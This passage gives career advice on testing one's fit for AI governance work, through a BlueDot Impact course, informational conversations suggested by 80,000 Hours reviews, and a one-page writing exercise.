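Both can test their fit before committing. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, offers a selective AI governance course that takes six full days or can be done part-time alongside a job. According to an 80,000 Hours career review, people trying to enter a new part of Washington often have 20 or 30 informal conversations with people already there. The engineer could hold many of these by video before giving up a salary. Another of its career reviews says that many government roles need less technical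 skill than applicants expect, and that clear writing and the ability to brief busy people often matter more. To test those skills, the engineer could write one page on how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, then give it to a friend who works in another field and has five minutes to read it.
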